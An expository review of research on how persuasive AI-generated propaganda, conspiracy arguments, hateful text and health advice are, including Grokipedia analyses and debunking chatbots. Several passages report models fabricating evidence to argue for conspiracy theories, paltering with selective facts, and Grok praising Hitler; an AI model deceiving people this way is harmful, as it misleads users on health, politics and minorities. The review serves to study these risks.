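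Longer texts give a writer more room to persuade and more room to wander. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably by Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. GPT-3 wrote three new articles on each subject, working from a sentence or two of the original and three unrelated propaganda articles that served as models of style. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults said whether they agreed with the main claims:

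| What people had read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Any of the GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles that made the intended claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each subject, from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

The original propaganda, written by humans, contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 52% of readers thought it well written. GPT-3's articles did at least as well on that question and on trustworthiness, but they persuaded slightly fewer people. One cause was that two of its 18 articles never made the intended claim. Without those two, the difference in persuasiveness was no longer statistically significant. Keeping to the point seems to have mattered more than writing clean sentences, as it did in the previous section's comparison of large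 and small models.

The 52.7% figure is probably too high. Goldstein and colleagues picked the best article on each subject based on readers' responses, so some of those articles will have scored best by luck. A propagandist could similarly test articles on a small audience first, but would then have to publish the best ones to a new audience.

GPT-4 was less convincing in a trial with shorter texts. Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, had 988 Americans rate 20 false statements about COVID-19, ten written by people and ten by GPT-4. Participants found GPT-4's statements less accurate than the human ones but were about as willing to share them. Overall, perceived accuracy and willingness to share were only weakly correlated (0.16).

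### Why the results conflict

The human texts in these trials came from very different sources. Spitale and colleagues searched Twitter, while Bashardoust and colleagues used the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact and an earlier study of fake news. Fact-checkers tend to examine claims that have already spread, so the second study compared GPT-4's texts with some of the more successful falsehoods of the pandemic. Some participants may also have seen those claims before, which would have made them seem truer. The researchers gave GPT-4 only a one-line request for an incorrect statement about COVID-19 and did not remove its weaker responses.

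The texts also differed in length and subject. The COVID-19 items were about a sentence long (one written by a person was "The second booster has 8 strains of HIV"), which left almost no room for better structure or smoother prose. Most people had opinions about the virus by 2023. Fewer would have had a view on whether sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria, one of the subjects in the propaganda trial, and people are easier to persuade on a question they have never considered.

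Human editing may matter more than any of these. In the propaganda trial, agreement varied by nine points depending on how much work a person put into the prompt and into selecting articles. The gap between the original articles and unselected GPT-3 articles was only four points. Articles from the same model can therefore be less or more persuasive than the human-written originals, depending on that work.

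When more studies are pooled, the average difference in persuasiveness between models and people is close to zero. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found models more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The individual results varied much more than chance would explain. When the analysis considered the type of model, the subject and the format together, models did better in conversations than with single messages. But it estimated six parameters from only 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that the pattern may be spurious. A larger meta-analysis by Huang and Wang covered 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, it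 found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effect on attitudes or behavior, though AI was less effective at changing intentions.

These averages are only a rough guide to how well model-written propaganda persuades, because many of the studies tested honest messages, such as encouragement to get vaccinated. Still, they don't suggest that a propagandist would lose much persuasiveness by switching to a model, which is far cheaper. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a state-backed website, found that AI tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

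### Whether readers recognize machine prose

Most readers can't tell when a machine wrote a text, so they can't protect themselves by trusting such text less. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to tell real profiles of job seekers, online daters and holiday hosts from profiles that models had written. In the three main experiments, people were right 50% to 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback improved their accuracy.

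People's answers followed a pattern, however, because they shared some mistaken ideas about how machines write. They were 5% more likely to attribute a profile to a machine if it had grammatical problems, although such profiles were 15% less likely to be machine-written. They also took long words as a sign of a machine, but people had written most of the profiles that contained them. Nonsense and repetition were valid clues, and people could have been right about 59% of the time by relying on those alone. The researchers then selected machine-written profiles that fitted readers' ideas of human writing. People judged these to be human 66% of the time, compared with 52% for profiles written by people.

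Clean grammar can help machine-written text pass as human. GPT-3's tweets had this advantage in the trial by Spitale and colleagues, where people attributed 63% of them to human users, the same share as for real tweets.

People who often use chatbots for writing can be much better at recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to sort magazine and newspaper articles from articles that models had written under the same headlines. Four of them rarely or never used models for writing. They caught 57% of the machine articles but also mistook about half of the human ones for machine writing, and they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five often used models in their writing work. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles, even though the researchers had paraphrased some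 of the machine articles or told the model to make them sound more human.

The skilled readers looked for words that models overuse, formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that people make more grammatical errors than models do, while the inexperienced readers believed the opposite. But five people are too few to show how common this skill is. The researchers also recruited four of them because they resembled the first, who had done very well. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model, and none of the articles it had written to sound human.

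Subject expertise doesn't seem to be enough to recognize model-written text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which peer reviewers in computing did not do significantly better than chance at identifying whether a person or a model had written research abstracts. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that training on its own has raised accuracy only to about 55%. Software now does much better. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that leading models match specialized detectors and almost never mistake human writing for a machine's.

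A more recent trial gives weaker evidence than its conclusion suggests. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, gathered 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people and concluded that people cannot tell machine news from human news. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, so the comparison depends on very few human ones. An earlier paper from the same project, *Eroding the Truth-Default*, used 918 judgments and reported that GPT-4's text seemed far more human than that of other models, which it attributed to GPT-4's fluency. In the larger sample, GPT-4 scored about the same as the other models, including much smaller ones.

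Readers may not discount a text even when they know an AI wrote it. In an experiment by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), labeling persuasive messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The participants in the conversations described next also all knew they were talking to an AI.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model is better at talking people out of a conspiracy theory than into it, as would be expected if false claims are harder to defend than true ones. The paper reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. They then exchanged messages with a model,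 usually for five to ten minutes, and rated the theory again. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory as a confident expert, and in three of the experiments they also let it invent evidence. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

| Model | Change in belief after arguments for the theory | Change after arguments against it | False claims among arguments for it |
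|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o raised belief about as much as it lowered it. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard model argued for the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. After standard GPT-4o used invented evidence to argue that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behavior, one participant's estimate of the chance that this was true rose from 49% to 99%.

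The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory more often persuaded people that it might have some truth to it, while arguments against it sometimes led them to abandon it.

People also liked the model better when it was misleading. In the first experiment, they rated its misleading arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, against 3.84 for its honest ones, and said the misleading arguments gave them more new information. They found the model more collaborative and no more biased when it was misleading. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after arguments for the theory and by 0.37 after arguments against it. Everyone had picked a theory they partly believed,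 so the honest arguments had to contradict them, which may partly explain these results. The same model wrote for both sides, presumably with equal fluency, and readers did not detect which arguments contained fabrications.

Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference.

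### Correction, accuracy and refusal

If participants had heard the case for a theory, the researchers told them after the second rating that the AI might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then read the conversation and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19 points in the first experiment and 15 in the second, leaving it 6 and 3 points below its starting level. The participant who had become almost certain about chemtrails ended at 10%.

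This is encouraging, but the correction came under ideal conditions. It followed within minutes and addressed the exact claims each person had just read, and people had learned that the first conversation was a deception. Someone who sees a general fact-check a week after talking to a chatbot has none of these advantages.

In the third experiment, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, but did not measurably weaken the arguments against the theories. The rise shrank partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14 points. When the model did argue as instructed, its effect was 64% as large as in the second experiment.

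The remaining effect shows that a speaker has little need for outright lies. A model can select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. A fact-checker who examined such a conversation claim by claim might find nothing to flag. The results for the other models also suggest that making more false claims does not make a model more persuasive. Gemini 3 Pro's claims for the theories were false more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6's, but Gemini raised belief by less.

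GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it mostly did not follow the researchers' instructions. When told to promote a theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 63%, and refused outright in 16%. On average, belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The other three models in that experiment complied at least 88% of the time. Developers have since released newer models, so the comparison is best read as evidence that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions, and that several leading developers had not done so at the time.

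### Believing a theory and posting about it

Before and after the conversation, people in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. After arguments against the theory, the proportion who would post in favor of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. After arguments for the theory, willingness to post in its favor rose by about 9 points with Claude or Grok, just short of statistical significance, and did not change with Gemini.

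Changes in belief can't explain the gap, since these models moved belief by similar amounts in both directions. People may be more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, people misled by a chatbot will often keep the belief private, which limits how far it spreads. But nobody in the experiment posted anything, and a private belief can still affect whether someone takes a medicine or votes.

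### The number of claims

Models persuade people more in conversation than through a single written message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on political issues with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The prose was presumably about equally fluent in both formats, so something other than fluency must explain the difference.

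To find out what made the models persuasive, the researchers tried different instructions, such as telling a story, appealing to the listener's moral values, or concentrating on facts and evidence. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral appeals did worse than that simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions tested.

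The models tended to be less accurate when they made more claims. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that conversations combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would contain 22.1 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

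The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But persuasion was also unrelated to the number of inaccurate claims once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

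### Models against expert debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the importance of quantity more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the political issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. In text conversations, the debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and leading AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 and took a minute and a half.

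The models also influenced how much people donated. Canvassers from a fundraising firm that had worked for Save the Children raised an extra 6.6 pence per person out of a £1 bonus, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised an extra 21.3 pence. Neither result involved deception, but this is one of the few trials to record real behavior. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

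In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), a model influenced people taking a quiz more than paid human persuaders did, and its use of emphatic words accounted for part of the difference. Against the debaters, however, the models used fewer emphatic words than the people did, and adjusting for this did not reduce the models' advantage.

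Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to people's feeling that the other party had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

The researchers then limited the models to the debaters' pace and about the same number of words. Claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practiced against them. The models could still write fluently, so fluency can't explain their earlier lead. The restriction changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, but in a separate analysis the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

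Debaters write well too, so the result doesn't show how a clumsy writer would have done with the same arguments. Testing this would require a trial in which a model makes the same 37 claims at the same speed, once in clean prose and once in prose full of mistakes. The trials so far show that false text from a model can change people's minds, and the best evidence suggests that this is because of how much apparent support it gives for its claims.

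## Generated hate and extremist text

Polished wording may help hateful text more than it helps other falsehoods, because so much hateful text is crude. Readers, moderators and software filters can recognize a slur. When the same hostility is written as a reasoned argument, a set of statistics or an encyclopedia entry, a filter may miss it, and readers who would dismiss an insult may think it deserves an answer.

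### Harm with and without persuasion

Hateful text can hurt its targets without convincing anyone, so its credibility matters mainly for its effect on other readers. *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media* lists weaker norms against discrimination among the harms that hate speech does to society. A text can recruit people only by persuading them, but it may help make a hostile view seem normal if readers merely come to see it as respectable.

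*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research which found that stereotypes and slights were psychologically damaging to members of minority groups even without slurs or swearing. Removing the slurs from a hateful text may therefore make it more acceptable to outsiders while much of the harm to its targets remains.

Good writing could also make hateful text more harmful without making it more convincing, by helping it get past moderators. Suppose people submit 100 crude and 100 well-written hateful posts to a website, which removes 90 of the crude ones and 20 of the well-written ones. Readers then see 10 crude posts and 80 well-written ones. Even if all the posts were equally persuasive, the well-written ones would have eight times the total persuasive effect.

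### Insults and arguments on social media

Human-written posts give some idea of how readers respond to hostility presented as an argument. In *On the rise of fear speech in online social media*, Saha, Garimella and colleagues (2023) studied Gab, a social network with little moderation. They distinguished hate speech, which insults or humiliates a group, from fear speech, which presents the group as a threat. They trained a program on about 10,000 posts labelled by four experts and 103 crowdworkers, and used it to find roughly 400,000 fear speech posts and 700,000 hate speech posts from 2016 to 2018.

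Fear speech was hard for software to detect. Perspective, a Google program that scores toxicity from 0 to 1, gave the labelled fear posts an average of 0.51, compared with 0.69 for hate posts and 0.47 for ordinary ones. A filter strict enough to catch most of the fear speech would probably remove many ordinary posts too.

Fear speech also spread better among people who didn't write such posts themselves. The researchers examined 179 of these users, each of whom followed at least one frequent poster of fear speech and one of hate speech. About 1.5% of the posts that reached them were fear speech and 2% were hate speech. Yet they reposted an average of 1.10 fear posts and 0.28 hate posts, so they were roughly five times as likely to repost a given fear post as a given hate post.

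In a separate test, 246 people compared fear posts with hate posts and chose the one they believed more. Nine people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority chose the fear post in 69 pairs. But the posts in a pair made different claims, and many insults make no claim to believe or disbelieve.

Good prose probably wasn't the reason for the difference. The most popular fear posts used emotional language, an urgent tone and sometimes capital letters, and the same features lowered trust in the health posts that Witchel and colleagues tested. The fear posts also described supposedly real incidents and cited false statistics, which fits the finding from the persuasion trials that people respond to how much support a claim appears to have.

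The labels are also uncertain, because people often disagreed about which posts were fear speech and the program's labels were only a little over 70% accurate in the researchers' checks. Saha and colleagues ran the same program on about 4 million tweets and found some 400,000 fear posts but only 31,000 hate posts, which they took as a sign that Twitter was removing open hate. However, they had collected the tweets by searching for keywords from the subjects of fear speech, and they set a higher confidence threshold for labeling a post as hate than as fear. Both choices would have increased the number of fear posts relative to hate posts even on a site with no moderation.

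### Hate without slurs

Language models can produce indirect hostility in bulk. To help developers train better filters, Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Half the statements were meant to be hostile and half harmless. Across both halves, the statements averaged 90 characters, and about 98% contained no slurs or profanity.

A group of 156 crowdworkers judged 792 of the statements, with three people rating each one. For 90.5% of the statements, most of the raters thought a person was the author. The figure was slightly higher for hostile statements (92.9%) than for harmless ones (90.2%). But GPT-3 had written every statement in the test, so a rater who always answered "human" would have seemed completely fooled. Without human-written statements for comparison, the test can't measure how well people distinguish GPT-3's writing from a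 person's.

Raters also scored how harmful each statement would be if a person had written it and if an AI had written it. The scores did not differ significantly, so people don't seem to excuse hostile text because a machine wrote it. But each rater answered both questions about the same statement, which may have encouraged consistent answers.

Hartvigsen and colleagues then tested whether their statements could improve HateBERT, an existing program for detecting hate. The scores below give the chance that the program rates a hostile statement as more toxic than a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.50.

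| Statements used for the test | Before training on ToxiGen | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SocialBiasFrames | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| ImplicitHateCorpus | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| New statements from ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.96 |

People wrote the text in the first three sets. Before training, HateBERT did little better than guessing on two of them and slightly worse on the third. Training improved its results on all four sets, so software can learn to recognize hate that contains no slurs. But the improvement was much larger for statements like those in the training data, and a filter may still miss hostility that takes an unfamiliar form.

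Stricter filters can also silence the people they are supposed to protect. Detectors at the time often flagged harmless sentences because they mentioned a minority, and some flagged a sentence that said racism was wrong. These detectors are now several years old, so their scores don't show how well current filters work.

### Imitating extremist writers

An extremist group's followers may be harder to fool than crowdworkers, because such groups often use their own jargon. In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, Baele, Naserian and Katz (2024) tested this with academics who had published research on the language of either ISIS magazines or incel forums, where men blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Baele and colleagues used a model to write paragraphs and forum posts in these styles, and mixed them with genuine ones and with unrelated texts.

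CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, published figures from a 2022 version of the study. In the first task, the academics didn't know that a model had written any of the texts, and had to decide which were from ISIS or an incel forum. They attributed the model's ISIS paragraphs to ISIS 87% of the time, about one percentage point more often than the genuine ones. In the second task, the researchers told them that a model had written some of the texts. The academics did only slightly better than guessing and had little confidence in their answers.

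Much of the model's output was obvious nonsense, and most of the rest became credible only after someone who knew the jargon had corrected small mistakes, such as errors of geography. Longer texts needed more correction, but they probably need less now because newer models are much better at keeping a long text coherent.

The experiment tested whether the texts seemed authentic, but even an authentic ISIS paragraph may persuade nobody. Text also doesn't always need to be polished to seem authentic. On a forum full of slang and insults, a post written like an encyclopedia article would stand out.

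Text from a language model can blend in by being crude, as a stunt in May 2022 showed. Yannic Kilcher, an AI engineer and YouTuber, trained a model on posts from a racist 4chan board and had a bot publish its output there. According to *AI Extremism* (Baele and Brace, 2024), Kilcher noticed that regular users couldn't understand why the board had suddenly become so popular. AI researchers condemned the stunt in an open letter.

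Baele and Brace think extremists gain mainly from being able to produce more propaganda, faster and in more languages. They cite an earlier argument that terrorist groups are short of people who can make propaganda. They say one person with a model's help could produce an entire magazine in a day, even someone who would otherwise have written poorly or not at all.

CREST also identifies risks for extremist groups that use generated text, including lower quality and a loss of legitimacy and authenticity. It expects that groups that take pride in their ideology or theology may be reluctant to have a machine write about it. A group might keep human-written material for its official website and use generated text on an unofficial Telegram channel.

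Fluent writing may matter more when extremists address outsiders. *Grievance, Pseudohistory, and AI*, published by the online extremism research network VOX-Pol, suggests that generated stories could mix fact with fiction and move from subtle to open extremism so gradually that readers hardly notice, whereas people who visit an openly extremist website usually see obvious hate at once. This suggestion is speculative. The technique is not new, however, and VOX-Pol also discusses a novel whose human author switched to open racial epithets in the second half, when readers may have become used to its hateful plot.

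### Grok and Grokipedia

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published both crude and polished examples of such text. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler, in what became known as the "MechaHitler" episode. Musk said that users had "manipulated" the chatbot, as The Intercept (2025) reported. Whatever the cause, anyone who saw Grok praising Hitler could tell that something was wrong.

Problems are harder to spot in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model. xAI launched it on October 27, 2025 with about 885,000 articles, as an alternative to Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all the articles and compared them with Wikipedia's on the same subjects. The 56% with a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia were very similar to the originals. The rest differed more and were usually much longer.

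The researchers also compared the two encyclopedias' sources, using a list in which Wikipedia's editors rate websites that they have often argued about:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

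A list made by Wikipedia's editors naturally favors Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for an affiliate of Wikipedia's parent organization. But Grokipedia also cited a smaller share of high-quality sources and a larger share of very poor ones than Wikipedia did, according to independent ratings of websites.

Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. These counts are tiny for an encyclopedia of Grokipedia's size. They also don't show why the sites were cited. An article about neo-Nazis, for example, might cite Stormfront as evidence of what they believe.

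Grokipedia's citations may still give a false impression of quality. Its articles cite about twice as many sources as Wikipedia's, and 19 of its 100 most-cited websites are academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. Readers who only glance at these citations could trust the articles more, as even random citations increased trust in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, reported that Richard Evans, a historian of Nazi Germany, tested Grokipedia for the Guardian and found that it gave chatroom comments the same status as serious academic work.

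The Guardian's *White nationalist talking points and racial pseudoscience* (2025) found Grokipedia entries that praised neo-Nazis and promoted white nationalist arguments and ideas associated with scientific racism. The Irish news site The Journal found that Grokipedia presented the "white genocide" conspiracy theory as a debatable idea with a basis in fact, and that one article had misnamed the man charged with a 2023 knife attack in Dublin that sparked a riot. The Intercept reported that the entry on Hitler did not mention the Holocaust until thousands of words in. A filter would find nothing to flag in such an omission, and a reader would need to know the history to notice it.

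Journalists look for the worst entries, so their reports can't show how common such material is. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin compared nearly 18,000 pairs of articles from Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Many of the Grokipedia articles closely resembled Wikipedia's, but a substantial number differed markedly in style, sources and political leaning. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes earlier findings that Grokipedia relies even more on unreliable sources for political or controversial subjects.

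Political slant is distinct from hate and doesn't always run in one direction. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Grokipedia's biographies of the most conservative politicians read as more conservative than Wikipedia's, while those of the most liberal politicians leaned further left.

These analyses cover Grokipedia's text and sources but not its effect on readers. Its direct audience may be small, as the title of Techdirt's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) suggests. But Posztos notes that other AI systems also consult reference works written by language models. A chatbot could therefore repeat a claim from Grokipedia to someone who has never visited the site, possibly without naming the source.

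### Talking people out of antisemitic beliefs

Models can also weaken the beliefs behind some kinds of hate. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment supported by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that opposes antisemitism. In January 2025, 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories described their belief and their reasons for it, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to change their minds. Others talked to the same model about working from home. A third group only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

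The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the conversation about working from home, and by 9.3 points compared with the statement, so the statement alone lowered belief by only about 4 points. The statement was presumably as well written as the model's replies, so the difference probably came from the evidence in the conversation or from the longer exchange. The comparison also makes it less likely that people lowered their ratings just to please the researchers, because the statement made it equally clear which answer the researchers wanted.

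A conversation has the advantage of addressing each person's own reasons, which varied widely. Of the claims participants made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory, which alleges a plot to replace white populations, 60% came from only one person each. A leaflet or general fact-check could answer only a few of these claims.

The debunking conversation had less effect on participants' feelings about Jews than on their beliefs. Participants rated how favorably they saw Jews from 0 to 100, and on average the conversation made no significant difference to these ratings. Among the 266 people who had started below 50, however, ratings rose by 7.3 points, or 25%, compared with the conversation about working from home. ADL's press release for the study, *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025), gives the 25% figure but leaves out the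 result for participants as a whole.

About five weeks later, 896 of the participants answered again. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 right after the conversation, then risen slightly to 70.3. But belief in the comparison group had also fallen by then, as extreme ratings often do when people answer a second time. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the original effect remained. The improvement in attitudes among people who had viewed Jews unfavorably is less certain, because a simpler comparison of the groups found no significant difference at five weeks.

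The conversations also worked less well for people with the strongest conspiracy beliefs and the least favorable views of Jews, who may be the least willing to talk to a debunking chatbot outside an experiment. Rabb and colleagues suggest building such chatbots into search engines and social media, or having people whom believers trust recommend them. They also warn that some believers might see the chatbot as part of the conspiracy, which could strengthen their belief.

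## Generated pseudoscience and false health advice

Under the National Science Foundation's definition, a claim is pseudoscience only if it appears scientific, so its author has to imitate the form of real research. That used to take some training, but a language model can do it in seconds. The harm from false health advice also depends more on readers believing it than the harm from hate speech does, because a false cure usually hurts people only if they take it.

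### What the form of science adds

Here is the false claim about antibiotics once more, this time as the summary of a trial:

> We randomly assigned 412 adults with influenza to a five-day course of amoxicillin or a placebo. Symptoms lasted an average of 4.1 days with amoxicillin and 6.4 days with the placebo (p < 0.001), in line with earlier findings (Harlow et al., 2019).

The trial, the figures and the reference are all invented. In real research, each feature of such a passage is a trace of work that somebody did:

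| Feature | What it normally shows | What a lay reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | A full paper gives the details | Whether the full paper exists |
| Methods | Someone carried out the trial | Whether a public registry lists the trial |
| Numbers | Someone measured the results | Whether the figures are consistent with each other |
| References | Someone read the earlier research | Whether the cited papers exist |
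| Neutral tone | The writer knows the habits of the field | Nothing |

Most of these checks can expose only a careless fake. A quick search would probably show that no such paper by Harlow exists, but a model could instead cite a real paper on amoxicillin and pneumonia, and readers would have to understand that paper to see that it was irrelevant. The numbers are even harder to check. Anyone can subtract the figures to find that symptoms were 2.3 days shorter with amoxicillin, but that doesn't show whether the figures are real.

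If a generated passage recommends antibiotics for influenza, looking up health agencies' advice is quicker than evaluating the passage itself. The agencies don't recommend antibiotics for influenza. This check works well for common illnesses but badly for rare conditions and new treatments, which may have no official advice.

In the experiments described earlier, irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless equations impressed readers without expertise, so a fake trial summary might well impress them too. But the trials on health advice have mostly used ordinary medical answers with few of the features in the table. They show how people respond to confident advice from a model, but not how much a p-value or a reference adds to their trust in it.

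### Answers from doctors and from GPT-3

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians judged the model's answers and rated 56% of them as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate. The researchers then assembled 30 answers by doctors, 30 accurate answers by the model and 30 less accurate ones. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten of these without knowing who had written them:

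| Average response | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Understood it (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Found it trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People trusted the model's less accurate answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and its accurate answers significantly more. Differences in willingness to follow the advice were not statistically significant. The two GPT-3 columns are the most useful comparison, because the same model wrote both sets of answers, presumably with equal polish. People judged the accurate answers valid only eight percentage points more often than the less accurate ones, so they were poor at telling the two apart.

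Typing errors may help explain why the doctors' answers were rated lower than the model's. In an answer about taping fingers to prevent injury, the doctor wrote "gt" for "get" and "circulaiton" for "circulation", while GPT-3's answer had no typing errors. Shekar and colleagues compared the answers' length, emotional tone and reading-ease scores, found no significant differences, and concluded that language could not account for the ratings. But these measures don't include typing errors, which lowered trust in the health posts that Witchel and colleagues tested. The doctors and the model also gave different advice, so the experiment can't show how much the typing errors mattered.

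The "low accuracy" label makes the result sound worse than it is, because an answer could receive it if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". A separate group of physicians rated all the answers without knowing the sources, and their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the doctors' answers and GPT-3's. Some of the public's trust in the less accurate answers may therefore have been reasonable. The participants were also only imagining that they were patients, so nobody acted on the advice.

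### Deciding what to do with a chatbot's help

In a larger trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home. There were ten in all, including a brain hemorrhage, gallstones and a common cold. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the problem with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ before deciding, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

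The models did very well when the researchers gave them the full descriptions, but much of that knowledge never reached the participants:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

After these conversations, fewer than 34.5% of participants' answers included a relevant condition. People who had used their usual sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. All the groups were about equally good at choosing a response. Overall, 43% of their choices were correct, compared with 20% expected from guessing and an average of 56% for the models alone.

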